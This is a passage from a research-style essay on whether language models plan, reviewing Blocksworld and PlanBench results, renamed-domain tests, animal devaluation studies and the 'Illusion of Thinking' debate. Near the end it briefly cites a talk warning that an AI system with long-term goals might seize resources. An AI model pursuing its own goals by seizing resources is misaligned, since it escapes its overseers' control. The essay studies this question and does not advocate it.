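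In the last test, the program took over more of that work. It showed the model the current board and a list of the valid moves, applied the model's choice, and repeated this for up to 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, made nearly 47 valid moves per puzzle on average but brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places.

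Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when given the valid moves. But each request showed only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, so a model had no record of which boards it had already visited or of any earlier plan. It was acting as a policy, and the ChessBench network had similar trouble finishing won games. A model could still have succeeded by working out a full solution at every request and playing its first move. The failures show that these models didn't do this reliably, but they don't show how well the models would have searched with a record of their earlier moves.

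All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The types of error are more useful, because researchers can look for them in any model's text. They include losing track of the board, which is a failure of the world model, and returning to an earlier board, which is a failure to keep track of the search.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies

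If reinforcement learning teaches a model to search, the trained model should solve problems that the original, or base, model couldn't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

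pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models did better with many attempts. For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, the model solves A in 90 percent and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 200 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 98 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A.

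The study found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. It concludes that reinforcement learning refines strategies the base model already has but adds no new ones, so the base model limits what this training can achieve. It also found that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can teach the model new patterns of reasoning.

One difficulty with this conclusion is that a language model gives almost any text some probability, so the size of that probability matters. Suppose a strategy requires five particular choices in a row and the base model makes each of them 5 percent of the time. It will complete the strategy about once in 3 million attempts. If training raises each choice to 90 percent, the model will complete it 59 percent of the time. The strategy is then new to anyone using the model, even though the base model already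 made each choice some of the time. Large values of k also give a model more chances to guess a short numerical answer without sound reasoning, though this is less of a concern with long plans.

The same example shows why ordinary reinforcement learning may fail to find such a strategy. If only one attempt in 3 million succeeds, training will almost never reward a success. Easier problems that need only one or two of the five choices would provide rewards earlier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model when the training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

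Knowing whether training sharpens a base model's existing habits or adds new strategies would not tell us if the resulting reasoning model searches. Ordinary training text includes worked solutions in which people try something, find that it fails and go back. A base model may therefore already search occasionally, and sharpening that habit would produce a model that searches often. Training could also add a strategy that involves no search, such as a new fixed procedure for Blocksworld.

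## Experiments that tell the three apart

To find out whether a system relies on search, a trained policy or a stored template, researchers change the problem in ways that should affect the three differently. The table lists five such changes, assuming that the system plans in only one way and that any search uses an accurate world model.

| Change | Explicit search | Amortized planning | Plan template |
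|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same structure | No effect | Worse, unless training covered many vocabularies | Fails if the names are the cue for finding the template; no effect if the structure is |
| New goal | New plan at once | Old behaviour, unless the goal is an input and training varied it | New plan if the goal fits the slots |
| New rules | New plan once the world model includes them | Old behaviour until retrained, unless training covered such changes | Invalid plan if a stored step becomes illegal |
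| More computation | Better answers, up to a limit | No change in a single pass | No change once the slots are full |
| Larger problem | Still correct, but the work can grow very fast | Same work per step, more errors beyond the training sizes | Work grows with the length of the plan; still correct if the method is general |

Many of these predictions hold only under certain conditions. For example, a policy trained on a thousand vocabularies might handle new names as easily as a search does, so one result is rarely enough to tell the three apart.

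### New names for the same problem

Replacing the names of objects and actions is the simplest change, and it leaves the problem exactly as hard for a classical planner. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes this change in a collection of about 26,250 prompts for testing language models. A typical prompt contains a description of the actions in Blocksworld and when each is legal, a solved example, and a new problem that needs a plan. The description contains everything a planner needs, but a language model could instead rely on associations from its training text with words such as "block" and "stack".

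In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested this on 600 problems with three to five blocks. In their "Mystery" Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking one becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings as the names. The idea comes from Drew McDermott, who introduced renamed problems at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the planners worked in any domain.

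Without a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the ordinary names, 1 with the misleading words and none with the random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

They found a similar effect when they gave GPT-4's plans as drafts to LPG, a classical planner that can repair a flawed plan, much as CHEF repaired recipes. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan and 8.9 from GPT-4's draft. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's draft, so the drafts no longer helped.

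*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2024) reports that a language model given a renamed Blocksworld problem tended to write the actions of ordinary Blocksworld instead of the renamed ones. A template with slots for the blocks but fixed names for the actions would produce this error. The model must either have identified the problem as Blocksworld despite the new names or have defaulted to a kind of problem from its training data.

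A drop in performance after renaming doesn't prove that a system can't reason. People would probably make more mistakes too if they had to remember that feasting one object from another requires harmony. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test this. In their study, 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem, but nobody tried the renamed version.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) included a translation of the unfamiliar names in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have turned each Mystery problem back into ordinary Blocksworld before solving it. It solved only 10 percent of the Mystery problems, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary ones. If the names were the only difficulty, the translation should have removed most of this gap. GPT-4 evidently couldn't reliably combine translating with planning, even though language models are good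 at translation on its own.

The same researchers tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a week after its release. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading words and 37.3 percent of those with random strings. None of the ordinary language models they compared it with had reached 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, found the same pattern in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. By late 2024, changing the names still affected performance a great deal, but it no longer determined whether a model could plan at all.

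*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced progressively more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 tasks with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 with all of them. It always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed or illegal actions. The gradual decline suggests that the model used many of the names rather than a single one as the cue for a stored plan, but 40 tasks are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The tasks were also easy, since they came from a pool of 126 in which no plan needed more than ten steps and 15 tasks started with the goal already met.

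### A harder test with stronger models

Corrêa and colleagues published a much harder renaming test in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the International Planning Competition, then made a copy of each task with random strings replacing all the names. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked whether the plans were valid.

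| | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94 percent as many tasks with random names as with ordinary ones, so most of its success can't depend on words such as "block" or "truck". The inference that Valmeekam and colleagues drew from GPT-4's collapse therefore doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek-R1 solved about two-fifths fewer tasks with random names, and its Blocksworld score fell from 19 to 3.

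A model may still recognize a familiar problem under its new names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure and never identified the other four. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the grid on which an agent pushes things.

| Domain | Task | Ordinary names | Random names | Recognized |
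|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | Robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by elevator | 36 | 35 | No |
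| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | No |

The model lost 7 tasks in the four domains it didn't recognize (4, 1, 1 and 1) and a net 7 in the domains it did recognize. If its success on renamed tasks depended on recognizing the domain, it should have lost many more in the unrecognized ones. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling familiar domains can't account for all of the model's ability.

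This is good evidence against the simplest retrieval account, in which the model identifies the puzzle and then recalls its solution. But a model can use a template for a domain without naming the domain. Spanner tasks have a repetitive solution, which is to collect the spanners along the way and then tighten the nuts. The outline "collect what you need, then use it" fits many problems, and a model could apply it to random strings after working out which action collects and which one uses. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner.

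The small differences are also weak evidence, because each model tried each task only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 Spanner tasks with random names and 31 with ordinary ones. Either scores vary by several tasks from one attempt to the next, or the random names made the models work longer, which improved their scores. Either way, a loss of one task in a domain is too small to interpret.

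Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks, sometimes up to its token limit. A classical planner does the same work whatever the names are, so the model must have used at least some of the extra text to deal with the names. It may have translated the problem into familiar terms or checked the meaning of each string more often. It may also have compared more alternatives because it had fewer cues about which action to try first. The length of the text doesn't show which of these it did.

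The model's habit of moving every block to the table before building is easier to connect to a template. It resembles a sample GPT-4 plan in *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam and colleagues. There, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan takes the yellow block off and then moves the orange one. GPT-4 also took the red block off the blue one unnecessarily. But a search that stops at the first valid plan can waste moves too. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for a valid plan, so their scores don't distinguish a model that found an efficient plan from one that moved every block to the table first.

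The comparison with planners also does not account for computation. The planners had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task, and they often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The totals of 245 and 234 tasks were therefore reached with very different amounts of computation, though that difference does not show how a model arrives at its plans.

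### Changing the goal

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal is acting to reach a goal. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes three phases. First, rats learn to press a lever for food. Next, away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by injecting the rats with something that makes them ill after they eat it. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but no food arrives, so they can't learn anything new from the result. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

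Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the difference as one between searching a tree of possible futures and looking up a cached value, a single number for how much long-run reward an action has led to. Choosing by cached values is amortized planning in the broad sense.

In their example, pressing the lever drops a food pellet into a tray, and going to the tray then obtains it. Going to the tray first gains nothing. If a pellet is worth 1, the two systems store the following:

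| | Search | Cached values |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Lever leads to a pellet in the tray; tray leads to nothing | Lever 1, tray 0 |
| With a pellet in the tray | Tray leads to eating the pellet; lever leads to nothing | Tray 1, lever 0 |
| Value of eating a pellet | 1 | Not stored separately |

Suppose the pellet's value falls to 0. The search follows the path from the lever to the tray to the pellet and finds 0 at the end, so it gives no reason to press. The cached value of the lever is still 1, because nothing connects that number to the pellet.

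Cached values change slowly and only through experience. Suppose a learning rule moves each value halfway toward the value of what came next, and the rat keeps eating the spoiled pellets. On the first trial, the value of going to the tray falls from 1 to 0.5. The value of pressing the lever stays at 1, because going to the tray still had a value of 1 when the rat pressed it. The lever's value falls to 0.75 on the second trial and to 0.5 on the third. Experimenters deliver no food in the last phase so that this relearning can't be mistaken for foresight.

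Rats with moderate training press the lever much less after devaluation, and rats with extensive training usually don't. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are more certain. Cached values need much experience to become accurate, while a search accumulates errors with each step it looks ahead. This would explain why actions close to the reward stay sensitive to devaluation for longer. In an experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. After eating their fill, they went on pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less often. Whether these rats seemed to act from habit or to plan would therefore have depended on which action was tested. A test of an AI system could mislead in the same way if it examined only one step of a plan.

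Ignoring devaluation is not always a sign of an established habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats ignored devaluation after 2 or 8 training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. Experimenters also have to rule out that the treatment simply makes an animal less active. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice ate their fill before each test. On one day they ate the flavour they had worked for, and on another day a different flavour. They were equally full both times, so a difference in pressing had to come from the value of the particular reward. The equivalent for an AI system is a second change to the goal that looks just as unfamiliar but leaves the old plan valid.

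Drummond and Niv mention a third way to choose an action, which is to recall one past episode and repeat it. This corresponds to a plan template, and it can pass the devaluation test. If each remembered episode includes the food it led to, an animal that no longer wants pellets can recall an episode that ended in something else, and it would fail the test only if it had no such memory.

Some PlanBench tests give a language model a solved example and then change the goal. In one, the new problem has the same starting position and its goal lists the same conditions in a different order, so copying the example plan solves it. InstructGPT-3, an early OpenAI model, solved 467 of 600 such problems, compared with 41 of 600 new problems. In another test, only the first part of the example plan is needed. InstructGPT-3's score fell to 102, as you would expect from a model that copies without checking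 when the goal is met. GPT-4 solved 461 of the reordered problems and 392 of those that needed only part of the plan, so it was much better at stopping once it reached the goal.

A goal can also be made impossible, for example by requiring two blocks to sit directly on the same block. Five blocks have only 501 arrangements, so a program that searched them all would soon establish that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld problems to which they had added an impossible condition. The model correctly called 27 unsolvable, gave an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the problems used random names, it recognized 16 of the 100 impossible ones and wrongly declared 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible. These results make it unlikely that o1-preview searched systematically, but it could have searched some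 of the possibilities and guessed when it reached its text limit.

Passing a goal test is weaker evidence of search than failing one is evidence of habit, because a policy can take the goal as an input. A network trained on all 5,329 combinations of start and goal for four blocks could respond correctly when either changes, without comparing possible futures. Researchers can exclude some kinds of goal from the training data, such as all goals with two towers, but a network may generalize to those without searching. For a large language model, it's hard even to know which goals the training data covered.

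### Changing the rules

In animal experiments, the equivalent of a new rule is a change in what an action leads to. Drummond and Niv give the example of a driver who hears that the usual road home is blocked. A driver with a mental map can work out another route immediately, but one who relies on cached values can't use the news until reaching the roadblock, because the value of turning left at the first junction doesn't record which roads come after it.

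Researchers can state a new rule in the prompt and test whether a language model uses it. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, compared models' performance on familiar tasks and on versions based on an unusual assumption, such as addition in base 9. In base 10, 35 + 26 is 61, but in base 9 it is 62, because 5 + 6 is written as 12 and the 1 carries over. A model that has only learned the ordinary procedure will write 61. GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance on many of the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. The paper also used simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new assumption, because an error caused by misreading the rule is little evidence of how the model plans.

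The chess network that lost strength in Chess960 faced the same kind of test, but with a different starting position rather than different rules for moving pieces.

Blocksworld with room for only three stacks, the example from the beginning, would make a good rule test for planning because it breaks the table method. But the limit also makes many problems harder for any planner, and researchers might mistake this added difficulty for dependence on a template. To avoid that, they would have to compare the model's score on these problems with its score on ordinary problems that take about as much search.

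PlanBench has a test that looks similar but is easier to pass. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block, and the model has to make a new plan. GPT-4 solved 289 of 600 such problems, compared with 206 when it planned from the start. However, unstacking the block always puts it back in the hand and restores the position from before the accident, so the rest of the old plan works again. A system that can patch a stored plan would therefore pass without considering any alternatives.

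A system that fails under new rules might have followed a stored procedure, or it might have searched with a world model that still contained the old rule. Researchers can test the world model separately by asking the system which state an action leads to. In PlanBench, GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a sequence of legal actions in 191 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. With a world model that unreliable, even a thorough search would have produced many invalid plans.

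A success is also ambiguous if the new rule is common enough. Programmers and mathematicians write about other number bases, so a model may have learned a general method for addition that takes the base as an input. It would then only have to set the base to 9.

### More computation

More time should improve the answers of a search but not those of a single forward pass.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared models with and without extended reasoning on 93 problems from five domains. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 54 problems in its ordinary mode and 59 in its "thinking" mode, which took about four times as long. Gemini 2 Flash solved 22, and a version designed for reasoning solved 33 and took about one and a half times as long. Claude's small gain is better evidence of the effect of additional computation, because the Gemini versions differed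 in more than the time they took. The classical planner Fast Downward solved 91 of the problems.

Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because additional text can help a language model follow a stored procedure without losing its place or check a finished plan. The maze experiments with swapped traces showed that a trace can help even when it describes a search of the wrong maze.

More specifically, a system that searches should use more computation on problems that give it more to examine. On Mystery problems, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens as the shortest plan got longer, but the number levelled off for longer plans, perhaps because OpenAI had set a limit. However, plan length is only a rough measure of how much search a problem requires. A long corridor takes many steps but offers no choices, while a short Sokoban level may have dozens of promising pushes that lead nowhere.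 To test for search, researchers would need problems with equally long plans but different numbers of plausible wrong turns. A model that fills in a template should write about the same amount for all of them.

### Larger problems

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6 percent of them, compared with 97.8 percent of the small problems.

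Longer plans give a model more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the fall. With the same chance of error at every step, the model would still have solved 0.978^20, or about 64 percent, of the large problems, even if every small problem had needed just 2 steps and every large one 40. Each step must therefore have become less reliable as the problems grew. A learned procedure used outside the range of its training would show this pattern, and so would a search that ran out of tokens.

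The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested had far larger problems to solve, with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator task. Keeping track of so much is impressive, but neither kind of task requires search. The table method works for any number of blocks, and an elevator can carry passengers to their floors one at a time. Larger versions of these tasks therefore test whether a model can carry out a simple method for a very long time. The classical planners solved all 45 elevator tasks and Gemini solved 36, so it may have failed the other nine because of their length.

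Comparing sizes fairly also requires a measure of difficulty. Debnath and colleagues found that the number of objects is a mediocre guide to the length of the shortest plan, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 in three domains (1 would be a perfect match). A standard estimate from classical planning reached 0.93. It is calculated as if actions never undo anything, so a moved block is in both its old place and its new one. The estimate is the sum of the approximate number of actions needed to reach each goal condition separately. Researchers can use it to choose renamed or altered problems of similar difficulty without solving them first. But it predicts only plan length, and two problems with equally long plans can require very different amounts of search.

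Asking for the shortest plan would make problem size a better test of search, because the table method usually wastes moves and overlapping deadlocks force a planner to compare alternatives. The problems would have to be fairly large, because on small ones finding the best plan is barely harder than finding any valid plan. On PlanBench's problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 found an optimal plan in 198 of 600 cases, almost as many as when any valid plan would do. Of the 39 people who solved one of these problems, 35 found a shortest plan without being asked to. Corrêa and colleagues did not test for shortest plans, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding them.

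### Why one test isn't enough

A system can pass each of these tests without search. For example, it could learn the table method in a general form and identify the blocks by their role in the rules. New names wouldn't affect it, its template would fit any achievable arrangement of towers, and it could handle hundreds of blocks. It would do well on most of the language-model tests described here, but a crowded table or a request for the shortest plan would show that it wasn't searching.

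A broad policy, such as the network trained on all 5,329 combinations of start and goal, would pass every test of a new goal with four blocks. It might also give the shortest plans, if its training answers were optimal. Adding a fifth block or a new limit on the table would show how well it handles problems outside its training. A search with an outdated world model would work with new names, new goals and more blocks, and fail only when the rules changed.

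Researchers therefore need to compare one system's results across several tests. They can also combine the changes, for example by giving a model a Blocksworld problem with random names, a limit of three stacks and a request for the shortest plan. Each change removes a different shortcut, and the combination is less likely to have appeared in the training data. To find out where the model fails, they would first test each change separately and check that the model can predict the result of single actions under the new rules.

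If a model passed all these tests and also wrote more when there were more alternatives to compare, a single stored template would no longer be a plausible explanation, but a very broad learned function still would be. To rule out such a function, researchers would also have to test the written trace and intervene on the network's activations.

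## Why skeptics and proponents talk past each other

People who disagree about whether language models can plan often accept the same test results. They disagree because "planning" can mean producing valid plans, choosing a later step before an earlier one, comparing possible futures, or working toward a lasting goal. Several well-known arguments shift from one of these meanings to another.

### The argument that language models can't plan

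Kambhampati made the main skeptical argument in his 2024 essay, and *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) added a point about computing time.

1. Planning is a kind of principled reasoning. It requires searching for a plan, or being able to establish that a plan is correct.
2. Language models learn to predict the next token, and they spend the same amount of time on each token however hard the problem is.
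3. A system that learns and works this way does approximate retrieval.
4. Approximate retrieval neither searches nor establishes that a plan is correct.
5. Language models therefore can't plan.
6. They will therefore fail to produce valid plans when retrieval can't help, for example when a problem uses unfamiliar names.

The meaning of "planning" changes between 5 and 6. The conclusion that language models can't plan is about how they arrive at an answer, while the prediction is about whether the answer is valid. The prediction follows only if search or proof is the only way to produce valid plans for unfamiliar problems. The table method for Blocksworld is a counterexample, since it solves every ordinary problem without comparing alternatives.

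The opening premise also requires both search and a guarantee about the result, which don't always go together. AlphaZero searches, but after 800 simulations it can't guarantee that it has found the best move. The table method guarantees a valid plan without searching. AlphaZero therefore doesn't plan if planning requires both, and a language model that follows the table method without mistakes does plan if either is enough.

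The weakest step in the skeptics' argument is the inference that a model trained to predict the next token must be doing approximate retrieval. A training objective determines which outputs score well, but many different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Lehnert and colleagues trained networks on next-token prediction, and the networks learned to write correct records of A* searches for most new mazes. To predict those tokens, a network has to do much of what A* does. Ordinary text contains few such records, so chatbots may not have learned to search, but the result shows that next-token training doesn't rule it out.

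*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* makes a related argument more formally, treating a language model as a finite-order Markov kernel, a fixed rule that turns a limited stretch of preceding text into probabilities for the next token. It attributes output that looks like reasoning to statistical regularities. But a program that ran A* on the problem in its prompt and printed the next action would fit the same description, so we can't tell from the description which algorithm a model uses.

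The point about computing time is sound for a single forward pass. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of asking whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure can settle every such question within a fixed time, yet a model that answers yes or no takes no longer on a hard question than on an easy one. A model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited in this way. If one pass can carry out at most c steps of computation, writing T tokens allows up to cT steps. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply in a footnote, where they object that step-by-step prompts and training change the original task. In that case, the argument applies only to models that answer immediately.

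The prediction of failure was accurate for GPT-4. On average, only about 12 percent of its plans were executable and reached the goal. By 2026 the prediction no longer held for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best classical planner on the renamed tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, even though the only solved examples in its prompts came from other domains. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the tasks, even with ordinary names.

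These results don't refute the claim about mechanism. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) had already attributed this kind of progress to training on answers that pass a verifier. They call this "compiling reasoning into retrieval", which is similar to what other researchers call amortizing a search. They also write that it is still unsettled whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

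If skeptics count every success that follows training as retrieval, no test score could be evidence against their claim that language models only retrieve. The ChessBench network would be retrieving even when it solved a puzzle it had never seen. The claim would then mean that a learned function produces the models' answers, which proponents can accept.

The claim is more informative if it predicts where a model will fail. Kambhampati and colleagues predict that a model trained on problems of a certain size, such as multiplications with a given number of digits, will quickly get worse at larger ones. Training therefore has to continue with larger and larger problems.

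### Guarantees, cost and familiar problems

Some of the skeptics' other points hold whether or not language models search. When o1-preview appeared, Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged a large improvement but raised questions about its accuracy, efficiency and guarantees.

A language model on its own is neither sound nor complete. Corrêa and colleagues agree, and ran every plan through a separate validation program. Kambhampati's group proposes building such checks into the system. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a language model suggests a plan, outside verifiers check it and report any errors, and the model tries again. With accurate verifiers, the combination is sound, but it still can't find a plan that the model never suggests.

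GPT-4 could not do this checking itself. In one of the group's experiments, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Letting it criticize and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Kambhampati also warns against relying on a person to prompt the model until it gets the answer right. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues.

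The objection about cost is weaker than it was in 2024. Running o1-preview on 100 PlanBench problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Within months, DeepSeek-R1 solved 97 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, almost the same as o1-preview, for about $2 per 100. Classical planners remain far cheaper to run. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a way to get some of the benefits of both language models and classical planners. A language model writes a solver for a whole family of problems, and people can then verify it and reuse it without calling the model again.

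Familiarity also remains a problem for proponents, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized half of the renamed domains from their structure. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested models on more basic questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65 percent. These scores are compatible with good results on whole plans, because each step of a plan needs only one legal action, not a list of all of them. But they suggest that the models' knowledge of the rules is unreliable, which would limit any search that depended on it.

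*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which compares ways for a language model to choose actions, also supports the skeptics. It reports that agents reasoning one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, even in fully predictable environments. Adding explicit look-ahead that evaluated whole sequences of actions kept the agents on a correct path for longer and helped them recover from mistakes. If the models had already been searching well by themselves, this addition should have made little difference.

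### From a valid plan to a goal of its own

The meaning of "planning" also shifts between steps in the other side's argument. Different people defend different steps, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the next.

1. The model produces valid plans for new problems, or represents a later word before it writes the words leading up to it.
2. It therefore plans.
3. It therefore searches, by comparing possible futures.
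4. It therefore pursues goals.

Corrêa and colleagues defend the view that a model that produces valid plans is planning. This is true by their definition, which counts any algorithm that finds a plan as a planner. They conclude that the strongest language models "might finally be able to plan" but don't claim that the models compare possible futures. Lindsey and colleagues meant something else by "planning" when they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before writing the line that ended in it. A model could represent a word in advance without producing a valid plan for any formal problem.

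Neither finding shows that a model searches. A model can solve Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the goal stacks, and it can select "rabbit" because that word has the strongest association with the first line.

Search doesn't show that a system has its own goal either. A navigation program searches for the best route to any address the driver enters, and it has no preferred destination between trips. A language model that searched for a Blocksworld plan would likewise be working toward a goal in its prompt. To show that the model had its own goal, researchers would need evidence that the same objective guided its choices across different tasks, including tasks whose instructions didn't mention that objective.

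Garriga-Alonso connected several of these steps in his 2023 talk. Networks trained on Sokoban solve more levels when they get extra time, which he took as a sign that they improve their actions step by step. He thought this was probably planning for the long-term goal of solving the level. This interested him because an AI system with long-term goals might try to seize resources, which are useful for many goals. But he had not yet tested whether the network evaluates candidate plans.

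Later experiments on such networks confirmed that they form plans and use the extra time to complete them. The evidence for search was more mixed, because the network chose between routes largely by which one connected sooner. None of the experiments tested whether the networks had a goal that lasted beyond the level.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
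| The model produces valid plans | A checker accepts its plans for newly made problems | Plans that look sensible to a reader |
| It looks ahead | Changing its representation of a later step changes an earlier one | A probe that predicts the later step |
| It searches | Changing its evaluation of one future changes its choice | Valid plans, or look-ahead along a single line |
| It pursues a goal of its own | One objective explains its choices across many tasks, whether or not the instructions mention it | A search for a goal in the prompt |

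### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple set off the best-known version of this dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles. Each puzzle comes in different sizes, and a simulator can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
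|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
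| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

On every puzzle, success fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most models were well below their token limits. Versions of the same models without extended reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and also failed on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

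Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that the paper echoed and amplified Kambhampati's arguments. *The rise of reasoning machines* (Interconnects) objected that individual failures can't prove that models are unable to reason. The more detailed replies were about the puzzles themselves.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had hit limits on output length. Writing one Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191 moves). Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well short of this limit, and suggested that they chose to stop early. In someone else's repeat of the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

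The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* gives good evidence against the objection that the models stopped early to save space. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 255 moves, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. A model that stopped to save space would leave an unfinished list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the results.

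In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four disks. They usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Output length therefore can't explain all the failures.

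### Tower of Hanoi tests execution more than search

Failing at Tower of Hanoi is still weak evidence that a model can't plan, because the puzzle has a known procedure. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg by the same method, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

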